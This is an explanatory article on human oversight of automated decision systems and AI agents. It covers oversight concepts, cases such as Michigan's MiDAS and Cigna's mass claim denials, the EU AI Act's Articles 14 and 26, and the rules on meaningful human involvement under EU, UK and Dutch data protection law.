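# Human oversight of automated decisions at scale, and policy constraints on AI agents

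## What human oversight of automated decisions means

Human oversight of automated decisions means assigning people to monitor software that makes or recommends decisions about other people, and to step in when it goes wrong. Welfare agencies, hospitals, insurers and police forces all use such software, and European law requires human oversight of the riskier systems. But engineers, lawyers and psychologists use the term for arrangements that have little in common except that a person is involved.

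"Human oversight" is a loose term, as a hypothetical benefits office shows. Its model recommends decisions on 60,000 claims a month, and 3% of them, or 1,800, are wrong. A careful review takes 12 minutes, and each reviewer has 120 hours a month for reviewing. Suppose the office assures claimants that "a human checks it". This could mean that a caseworker reads each file and decides the claim afresh, which would take 100 full-time reviewers. It could also mean that a clerk clicks "approve" on each recommendation, or that a supervisor watches a screen of running totals and can press a button to hold back the day's letters. Or an auditor might read a few hundred old files every quarter and report the findings. The assurance would be true in some sense of all four arrangements, but a claimant whose payment was wrongly refused would fare very differently under each.

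### The basic terms

An automated decision is an outcome for a person or case that software produces, or recommends so strongly that staff usually adopt it. The part about recommendations matters because organisations often suppose that a decision stops being automated once an employee takes the last step. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), lists this among the flawed assumptions about oversight. The EDPS, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, cites an English police force, Durham Constabulary. In 2017 it deployed a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, and frequently followed the tool anyway. Where staff lean on recommendations this heavily, the EDPS advises, the organisation should presume that the system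 operates autonomously and supervise it accordingly. (This is practical advice; the EDPS disclaims any legal interpretation.)

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, such as running commands or making payments. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, a provider is the body that builds a system, or commissions it, and then sells it or otherwise brings it into use. A deployer is the body that uses the system in its own work and on its own authority. The benefits office is a deployer, and the firm that sold it the model is the provider. So the people best placed to notice a wrong refusal will often work for a different organisation from the people able to retrain the model.

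*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight that came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. Under this definition, oversight is deliberate. An organisation designates and trains people to do it, so a colleague who happens to notice an odd letter is not an overseer. The work is often distributed across individuals, levels of hierarchy and even organisations. Overseers monitor the system by comparing what it does with a benchmark, such as an error threshold or a legal standard. They also intervene by correcting an output, halting the process, escalating a case or having the system redesigned. To do so, they must understand when action is needed and have enough control to take it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe.

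The harm test is the hardest part to meet, because an office can count its reviewers, their hours and their signatures without learning whether the reviews helped any claimant.

Gaube and colleagues describe three ways of reducing harm, each harder than the one before. The easiest is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In the benefits office, a claim with contradictory income records would go to a caseworker. The system must be designed to flag such cases, and the EDPS warns that many systems have no mechanism for doing so. Without one, the handover never happens. Error detection is harder because the reviewer has to pick out wrong recommendations that look like all the others. The hardest is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, in which reviewers correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone well enough that people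 and system together do better than either would alone. When most outputs are right, even a low rate of mistaken changes can outweigh the corrections. Suppose the office's reviewers saw every case, corrected half of the 1,800 errors, and wrongly changed just 2% of the 58,200 sound recommendations. They would remove 900 errors and add 1,164, leaving the office with 264 more errors than if no one had reviewed the cases.

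Oversight also happens at different distances from the individual case. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers, using a hospital as their example. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects a mistake in an AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a designer watches for drift, a change in the model's performance over time, and eventually has the system retrained. In compliance oversight, a compliance officer uses reports from patients to order retraining. The layers catch different faults. A benefits reviewer who sees one refusal at a time cannot tell that the model refuses single parents too often. An analyst could find that pattern in six months of figures, but too late for the parents already refused. One person may have a role in several layers. For example, the radiologist who overrides reports may also report recurring mistakes to the designer. When Gaube and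 colleagues tried their framework on a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that sharing the work would leave neither clearly responsible.

### In the loop and on the loop

Practitioners usually sort these arrangements with a spatial metaphor. A human is in the loop when no decision takes effect until a person acts on it, as when letters in the benefits office wait for a click. A human is on the loop when the system acts by default and a person monitors it and can intervene, as when the letters go out at midnight unless a supervisor stops them. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think the metaphor has caused confusion and replace it with a causal test based on what the process produces if the person does nothing. If it produces no effective decision, the person's contribution is constitutive, and the person is a gate. If it produces a decision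 that the person could have prevented, modified or overridden, the contribution is corrective, and the person is a switch. A well-known scale of automation levels puts "the computer acts if the human approves" right next to "the computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts", but Baum and Laux think the human's role changes in kind between these two levels.

The test applies to a process rather than a job title. In Baum and Laux's example, a car requires the driver's confirmation before changing lanes but picks its own route around traffic. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Similarly, a caseworker could be in the loop for refusals and on the loop for awards.

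Corrective involvement also varies in timing. It is synchronous if a person can still stop the decision at hand, and asynchronous if they can change only later decisions, as in a weekly audit of letters already sent. A weekly review is still synchronous if the office holds that week's letters until someone has reviewed them. Baum and Laux add an anticipatory mode, in which a person sets limits before the system runs and revises them after seeing how it behaves.

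Baum and Laux conclude that having to click "approve" on every case does not by itself make someone an overseer. They define oversight as supervising a process from outside it, whereas a person whose click the process needs is part of it. An overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the process consciously and to intervene, be in a position to do so, and be able to reduce risk substantially by doing so, none of which is required to click "approve". The same person can hold both roles, but the roles conflict because the employee must keep the queue moving while also questioning the decisions in it. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer at a higher level, or building the software to show when the operator disagrees with an outside benchmark.

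Common usage is broader and counts sign-off on individual decisions as oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the human in the loop as a common approach to oversight, though they argue that current versions work badly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval checkpoints as a form of oversight alongside monitoring and batch review, and *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) notes that traditional frameworks describe oversight using both in-the-loop and on-the-loop models. The AI Act's article on human oversight, which Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) reprint in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, also requires a form of sign-off, in which two people must separately verify certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them.

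The disagreement is partly about terminology. Baum and Laux say they are proposing a usage, not surveying existing ones, and they allow that a gatekeeper can also be an overseer. A caseworker with the file, the 12 minutes and the authority to reject a recommendation may well reduce harm, whatever the role is called. The distinction still matters for evidence, because a log showing that someone approved all 60,000 cases proves that the process had an approval step but not that anyone examined the cases.

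### What the person is there for

How well an oversight arrangement works depends on its purpose, which policymakers rarely state. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine roles that policymakers might intend a human to play. Some have little to do with the quality of decisions. The person may be there to slow the system down, to preserve a job, or to show that somebody took action. For decisions about individuals, three purposes matter most.

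One purpose of human oversight is to reduce errors. Fraud findings by Michigan's unemployment agency allow a rough comparison of decisions made with and without it. The agency's computer system, MiDAS, accused claimants of fraud, in many cases without any human involvement. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports the agency's later review of 62,784 findings from 2013 to 2015 that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had resolved alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. Cases were not assigned at random, so the gap may partly reflect which ones reached investigators, and a 44% reversal rate is still high. Most of the reversals involved people who had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat, and intent is hard to infer from wage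 records.

Another purpose is respect for the person affected. Some argue that letting a machine decide an important matter about someone reduces that person to data, however accurate the decision. Crootof and colleagues describe a strong form of this argument, in which a human's presence in itself makes a decision more humane. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom they cite, dismisses this view as "neo-Luddite". They find a weaker form more palatable, in which the human helps by doing something, such as hearing the person's particular circumstances or giving them a chance to contest the outcome. Under either form, a model that made no errors might still need human involvement.

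The remaining purpose is to make someone answerable for the result. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person may legitimately carry responsibility if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A person who lacks these becomes what the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", there to absorb blame. The opposite failure is that nobody is answerable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an Indian ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, where no identifiable person bore effective responsibility when someone was denied food.

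The powers a human overseer needs depend on the purpose of the oversight. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the outcome, while someone who explains decisions must understand how they were made but need not be able to change them. Crootof and colleagues remark that a person who serves as a scapegoat may only need to be present.

Human oversight can serve one purpose while failing another, as the American health insurer Cigna shows. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that a company system let Cigna's doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. Over two months the company's doctors denied more than 300,000, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, published by Becker's Payer Issues, quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying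 "We literally click and submit" and adds that many states require medical directors to review patient files before such denials. In a reply read out on PBS, Cigna said the process pays providers quickly and leaves medical directors time for more complex reviews.

In Baum and Laux's terms, Cigna had a human in the loop for all 300,000 denials. A doctor signed off on them, so a patient or regulator had a named person to hold responsible. But the signature was almost no use as a check on errors, because the evidence of a mistake would have been in the file, which nobody opened. For the same reason, the patient got no hearing. Even the doctor's answerability was limited, because a doctor with 1.2 seconds has the power to decide but neither the information nor the time. The figure of about 80% overturned, from ProPublica's later report on a congressional inquiry, concerns requests for prior authorization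 and not this system, so it doesn't show how many of these denials were wrong.

### When there is no single decision to review

Mitchell and colleagues recount that oversight of scoring models centred on whether a single output, a prediction or a risk score, was correct. An agent is harder to review because it takes many steps, often faster than a person can read them.

Suppose the benefits office later adds an AI agent that can issue small emergency payments. To handle one request, the agent might read the message, search for the claimant's record, check recent payments, judge how urgent the need is, choose an amount, send the money and write a note for the file. The payment depends on the earlier steps, so if the agent opened the wrong person's record, the amount may look reasonable only because it fits that person's circumstances. Whether a human overseer can catch such an error depends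 on their role in the process. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone may set the goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch the stream of actions or investigate afterwards, and that each role comes with different information. A user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of the commands that carry it out.

Some harms build up over many steps, even when each step is reasonable. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group whose agent answers mail and schedules meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approves every item, she defeats the purpose of having the agent. If she reads only summaries, she may miss what she cares about. Over a week, sensible scheduling choices can together push aside her students' requests for supervision. The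 benefits agent could likewise make payments that each satisfy the rules but together empty the emergency fund by the tenth of the month.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) says that oversight must cover "a trajectory of actions", along with the decisions the agent delegates and the data it discloses. The *Singapore Consensus* accepts that people cannot approve each action in a long chain, and recommends that they make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and how reversible the action is. Baum and colleagues propose doing much of the work before the agent starts. The person responsible would write down the agent's purposes, its limits and the conditions under which it must stop and ask, then inspect what it did and revise the document. They concede that current technology may not support this well enough for high-risk uses, and say that the organisation should then delay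 deploying the agent.

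## What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and the deployer must assign capable people to oversee it. Neither duty applies yet, because the EU postponed both in July 2026, and the earlier of the new start dates is in December 2027. Both duties cover only high-risk systems, so an organisation must first determine whether its system is one.

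### Which systems are high-risk

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law regulates and a third party must assess. In the second, the system's purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers specific uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and border control. The annex lists assessing whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, so the model in the hypothetical benefits office would almost certainly be high-risk.

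The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission took comments until 23 July 2026, according to its summary page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. It does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

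Under the draft, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider assesses this itself before the system goes on the market, and market surveillance authorities supervise the assessment. A provider cannot avoid a high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them elsewhere.

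The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not affect whether an Annex III use is high-risk, because it cannot change what a system is for. The benefits model would have the same status whether a caseworker decided every claim afresh or a clerk clicked "approve". Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, a person's meaningful involvement can take a decision outside the rule on automated decisions. The AI Act instead makes human oversight a requirement for high-risk systems.

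There is an exemption, which the Commission calls the filter, and human involvement plays a small part in it. A provider may treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if the system does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
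- prepares material for an assessment that comes later.

The Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly. In the benefits office, a tool that flags incomplete forms for staff to return might qualify, as might one that looks up the relevant legislation for a caseworker. A tool that recommends an outcome on a particular claim would not count as preparatory. Even sorting a claimant's documents into "useful" and "less useful" would probably go beyond a narrow procedural task, because it involves judging the evidence.

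A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation or likely behaviour. It would be hard to build a model that judges benefit claims without having it profile people. A provider that claims the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

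Under the draft, the European Commission would classify several AI systems as a single system if they work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. This would stop a provider from splitting a high-risk system into small modules and exempting them one at a time. The draft extends the principle to agentic systems that work through linked actions. In the benefits office, even a clerical task such as searching for a claimant's record becomes part of the decision when the emergency-payment agent uses the search to decide who gets money. The whole agent would then be high-risk if the payments count as essential public assistance. A clerical component stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and nothing it produces materially influences the decision.

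According to the European Commission, a deployer that uses a system not classified as high-risk, including general-purpose AI, for a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's obligations. So if the benefits office turned an ordinary AI assistant into an agent that decides on emergency payments, it might have to meet the design requirements as well as supply the overseers. The assistant's vendor might still have obligations too. If the vendor advertises its product as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the product's intended purpose.

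### What the provider must build

Article 14 sets out the design requirements. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, starts with a general duty and then lists specific abilities that the people overseeing the system must have.

Under the general duty in paragraph 1, providers must design and develop high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The word "effectively" matters because much of the rest of the article concerns what overseers are able to do, not what they achieve.

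Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from using the system as intended and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, especially risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Because oversight supplements those requirements, a provider couldn't defend a badly inaccurate benefits model by arguing that caseworkers will catch its mistakes.

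Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a button that holds back the day's letters, or instruct the deployer to have a senior caseworker read every refusal to a claimant with children.

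Paragraph 4 requires the provider to enable the people assigned to oversight to do five things. The examples in the table come from the invented benefits office.

| Article 14(4) | Overseers must be able to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Caseworkers know that the model copes badly with irregular earnings, and can see when refusals suddenly rise |
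| (b) | remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Training explains how easily a reviewer can wave through a wrong refusal |
| (c) | interpret its output correctly | The screen shows which facts led to a recommended refusal |
| (d) | decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A caseworker can award a benefit that the model would refuse |
| (e) | intervene in its operation or stop it in a safe state | A supervisor can halt new decisions without interrupting payments that claimants already receive |

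Paragraph 4 requires the provider to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and does not require it to ensure that anyone uses them. It also doesn't set a share of decisions that a person must review, so the benefits office need not hire 100 reviewers to check every claim. A caseworker can have the power to override the model "in any particular situation" while reviewing very few claims. Even an on-the-loop arrangement might satisfy the article, provided it is proportionate to the risk.

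Paragraph 5 is stricter, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. It is the only part of Article 14 that itself requires people to confirm a system's output before the deployer acts on it. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match.

The two-person check in Article 14(5) has a wide exception. The check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in these fields could lead to someone's arrest or removal from the country, so the article's strictest rule may not apply in some of the cases where people most need it. Where the exception applies, paragraph 5 does not require even one person to check the match, though the system must still meet the rest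 of Article 14.

### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. The central one is to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions include having a senior caseworker read certain refusals, the benefits office must do it.

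The four conditions are easier to illustrate than to measure. A reviewer who doesn't know benefits law lacks competence, and one who has never seen how the model fails lacks training. A reviewer who needs a manager's signature to depart from a recommendation lacks authority. One who has 90 seconds for a file that takes 12 minutes to review carefully surely lacks support. But the Act does not specify a staffing level, a number of training hours or a minimum time per case. An inspector who thought the office had too few reviewers would have to base the argument on the word "necessary".

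The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, added Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines, which may provide more detail. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

The same regulation also relaxed the Act's separate duty on AI literacy, which applies to all providers and deployers. They must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. People assigned to oversee high-risk systems must still have the training their role requires.

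Under Article 26, police officers who use biometric identification to look for a particular person in recorded material must obtain authorisation in advance or within 48 hours, with some exceptions. They must also document each use.

### When the duties apply

The rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026 to systems listed in Annex III and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. But the technical standards were late, and many member states were late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Union concluded that keeping the original dates would raise costs unnecessarily. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products.

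If the first unit of a model lawfully reaches the market before the relevant date, the rules do not apply to that model, including later copies, unless its design then changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. So the benefits office could run a model it installed in 2026, unchanged, for more than three and a half years before Articles 14 and 26 applied to it. A private health insurer that priced its policies with an equally old model would have no deadline, as long as nobody significantly changed the design.

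The duties may also narrow for AI in products. The amending regulation lets the Commission limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems this covers.

### A worked example from Spain

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has written a non-binding guide to how an organisation might comply with Article 14. One of its two invented examples, which resembles the benefits office case, is a system that predicts which families are at risk of social exclusion and proposes an amount of aid for each.

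AESIA starts with what people need to know. Officials who grant the aid should receive information in ordinary language about how accurate the predictions have been and whether the system treats similar families alike. Technicians should have the same information in technical terms. A family that the system turns down should be able to learn why, and what would have to be different for it to qualify. (Article 14 is about overseers, so explaining decisions to families goes beyond its text.)

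To address automation bias, AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode. The system deliberately proposes an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and supply the right range. The provider builds this mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in later training. AESIA would confine it to test environments, because a deliberate error in the live system could lead to a wrong decision for a real family. But an official who knows she is in a training exercise may look harder than she would in her daily work, so her success is only weak evidence that she would usually catch such an error there.

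AESIA then has the official use the family's economic and social information to validate every amount before the system grants it. It generally recommends this human-in-the-loop arrangement for high-risk uses, even when there are many decisions, but acknowledges in the same passage that high volumes often make it impossible for a person to intervene in every action. If the benefits office had 20 reviewers instead of 100, it could still nominally follow AESIA's advice by having a person validate all 60,000 recommendations a month, but each would get only 2.4 minutes, a fifth of the time a careful review takes.

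The guide's alternative is "on the loop" oversight, which AESIA defines narrowly, as a person acting after a fully automated decision and able only to reverse it. AESIA advises against this for most high-risk uses because harm to someone's rights may be hard to undo. It does not consider a supervisor who can hold back a batch of letters before they go out, which would avoid part of that problem.

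Whichever arrangement a deployer chooses, AESIA wants a way to switch the system off immediately and a plan for continuing the work without it. The system should also record what it proposed and what the official finally did. The office could then count how often its reviewers disagree with the model, though the count would not show who was right.

### The draft standard

Article 14 is written for lawyers, and harmonised standards are meant to give engineers the detail they need to build an interface. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, once the EU has published a standard in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April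 and August 2025. By 21 October 2026, only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management.

The standard for human oversight is a draft called prEN 18229-3. AESIA's guide refers to an earlier plan to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in a single document, but oversight now has its own part. DIN, the German standards institute, ran the consultation in Germany and took comments until 7 October 2026. Neither DIN nor the European bodies appears to have announced the result. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary measure that lets delayed AI standards skip the formal vote if the draft does well in consultation. If they use this option here, any comments from the consultation will not be addressed until the next version of the standard.

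DIN sells the full draft of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) but publishes the table of contents for free. The headings show which problems the drafters thought an engineer should deal with, though not what the draft requires.

The draft begins with risk scenarios, then turns to the "reaction timeframe", presumably the time a person has to respond before harm occurs. Asking about this early is useful because the answer rules out some kinds of oversight. A daily check could catch a wrongly stopped benefit if the claimant has a week before the rent is due, but an emergency payment to the wrong person may be gone within seconds. Another heading covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, which is likely to matter for fast-acting agents.

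The three categories of oversight measure are retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the benefits office, these might be a weekly audit of past decisions, a warning that brings in a supervisor when refusals rise sharply, and a staff member who watches the system as it runs. None of the three headings mentions approving each decision before it takes effect, as AESIA recommends, though the text under one of them may allow for it. The closest heading, in the part on remote biometric identification, refers to technically preventing the system from releasing identifications that nobody has reviewed.

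The draft also has one heading on overload and conflict and another on reviewing who is assigned to oversight, neither of which Article 14 mentions. Overload is the main difficulty at the benefits office, where 20 people cannot do the work of 100, so a standard that made providers plan for it would fill a gap. Other headings cover "limitations on residual risk" and the conditions under which a provider may leave oversight measures to the deployer. These might restrain a provider that wanted to meet Article 14(3) mostly by writing instructions for the deployer.

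Finally, the draft separates four functions that Article 14 combines in two clauses. Their ordinary meanings suggest that each needs different software. To disregard a recommendation, a caseworker must be able to set it aside and decide from the file. To override it, she must be able to enter a different decision that the system will accept. Reversing a decision is harder, because a refusal may already have triggered a letter, a stopped payment and a notice to the housing department, and the system has to undo all of them. "Safe state transition" concerns how the system stops. If switching off the benefits model froze every payment in progress, a supervisor would hesitate to do it.

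### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14(4)(b) addresses automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. It requires only that the provider make it possible for overseers to keep in mind that they may trust the system too much. It does not require overseers to resist this tendency, or the provider to keep it below some level.

If the benefits office's provider supplied an excellent training module on automation bias and every caseworker passed the quiz, the clause, read literally, would be satisfied even if the caseworkers then approved all 1,800 of the month's wrong recommendations. They would all have been aware of the tendency. Experiments are needed to establish whether awareness protects reviewers from the bias, but compliance doesn't depend on the result.

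A rule demanding the absence of bias would be impossible to satisfy, because the tendency is common in people and a provider does not control how tired or hurried a customer's staff are. Paragraph 1 still requires a design that people can oversee effectively, and a regulator could argue that a system whose users approve nearly everything fails that test, however well informed they are. The regulator would find it hard to show that the design was at fault and not the office's workload.

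In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead of only requiring awareness of it, and they expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. Their criticism fits the way the two articles divide responsibility. The provider must make awareness possible, but the deployer sets reviewers' targets, hours and caseloads, and the sentence in Article 26 on assigning overseers doesn't mention automation bias. A deployer that overloads its reviewers might still breach Article 26, but a regulator would have to argue that the workload denied them the necessary support.

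Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the state of research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers to account. The draft standard may partly do this. DIN lists two clauses under the heading "Automation bias and human factors", one on awareness and one on testing for automation bias. A testing requirement would improve on Article 14(4)(b), because a test, unlike an awareness module, can produce a bad result. It is unclear from the headings who would run the test, on which reviewers, or what result would count as failure. The treatment is probably short, since both clauses and the start of the next topic share a single page, while remote biometric identification takes up about three.

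Even a strong testing clause would have limits. The draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it may do little about a deployer's staffing. If the provider tests the system on fresh volunteers with plenty of time, the results will be weak evidence of how caseworkers with 2.4 minutes per claim perform. Conforming to a harmonised standard is also voluntary, so a provider could decline to follow it and argue that the clause requires only awareness training. A regulator who disagreed would have to rely on the word "effectively" in paragraph 1.

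## When a person's involvement counts as meaningful in data protection law

When software makes a decision alone, data protection law in the EU, the UK and California gives the person affected certain rights, such as a right to have a human review the case, and places extra duties on the organisation. Unlike the AI Act's oversight duties, these rights and duties do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision.

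Organisations therefore have a motive to claim human involvement even when the person did very little. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which answers public comments on the state's new rules, some commenters warn that businesses already use minimal human involvement to get around New York City's law on hiring algorithms. Other organisations may not realise that the rules apply to them. The law firm Keystone Law (2026) reports that the UK regulator found this among recruiters.

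A useful test case is a clerk in the invented benefits office who has authority to change any result but sees only the model's score for each claim. She has 72 seconds per file, the time each of ten reviewers would have if they split all 60,000 cases.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision to stop someone's benefits has such an effect.

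There are three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. A benefits office would normally have to rely on an authorising law, because it has no contract with claimants, and people who need the money for rent are hardly free to refuse consent.

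The leading case on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores produced by the German company SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it gave her the score and roughly explained how it calculated scores, but would not disclose the factors or their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

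The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring and the bank could not explain it, since it generally did not know how the scoring worked. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains.

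The ruling leaves open how much reliance is "strong". As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court took its description of the lenders' behaviour from the German court. It is unclear whether a bank that overrode one low score in five would be drawing strongly on the scores.

It is also uncertain how far the ruling applies within a single organisation. The Court was concerned about a gap between two companies, but the benefits office both runs the model and issues the decision, so it could explain the whole process to a claimant. The office might argue that the score is only preparation and that the clerk decides, but she would then have to be meaningfully involved. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a token gesture is not enough, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also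 consider all the relevant data, which the clerk cannot see, although she has the authority to change the decision.

Agreement rates would be weaker evidence of reliance here than they seemed in SCHUFA. The benefits model is right 97% of the time, so a reviewer who read every file and caught every mistake would still agree with it in 97% of cases. An investigator would learn more by asking what the clerk could decide without the score. She sees nothing else, so she could decide nothing, and it is hard to imagine stronger reliance.

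### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to make meaningful involvement something organisations can design for. It consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), and published final guidance in July 2025. The draft quotes a complaint that court precedents are scarce, and draws on case law, academic research and the authority's own experience.

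The guidance has four parts, on human factors, technology and design, process, and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the people assessing a case must consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not take into account. At the benefits office, one such factor could be a letter in a claimant's file explaining why last month's earnings were unusual.

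The four headings also shift attention from the clerk to how the organisation has set up her work. Even if she is conscientious and well trained, she may fail to provide meaningful intervention because someone else designed a screen that omits the file and set a target of 50 cases an hour. Under governance, an inspector might ask whether any manager would notice if she never disagreed with the model. The guidance interprets Article 22 rather than adding a separate legal test, but it gives an organisation a better idea of what to fix.

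### The pending EU reform

Article 22 has not changed since the SCHUFA ruling, but it may. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) criticised the package for moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission's version would have stated that fully automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions.

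National governments seem to have resisted this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. A May draft by the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, again framed the article as a right not to be subject to such decisions. It appears to have kept one of the Commission's ideas, that automating a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would help a bank automate its lending, but not a benefits office that relies on legislation rather than a contract.

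The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations between the institutions could start only once the European Parliament settled its own position. The final text could still differ from the May draft. Its Article 22, as drafted in May, does not define meaningful human involvement, so it would leave the clerk's position as uncertain as it is now.

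### The UK test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision depends on profiling. This counts against the benefits office because the clerk has only a profile to go on.

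The larger change is that UK organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards. They must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Strict limits remain for sensitive data, so a disability benefit that depends on medical evidence would be harder to automate than a housing benefit based on income. The housing benefit office might do better to admit that the software decides and offer claimants a proper review on request than to insist that the clerk is involved.

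The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. The details could change until the final version appears.

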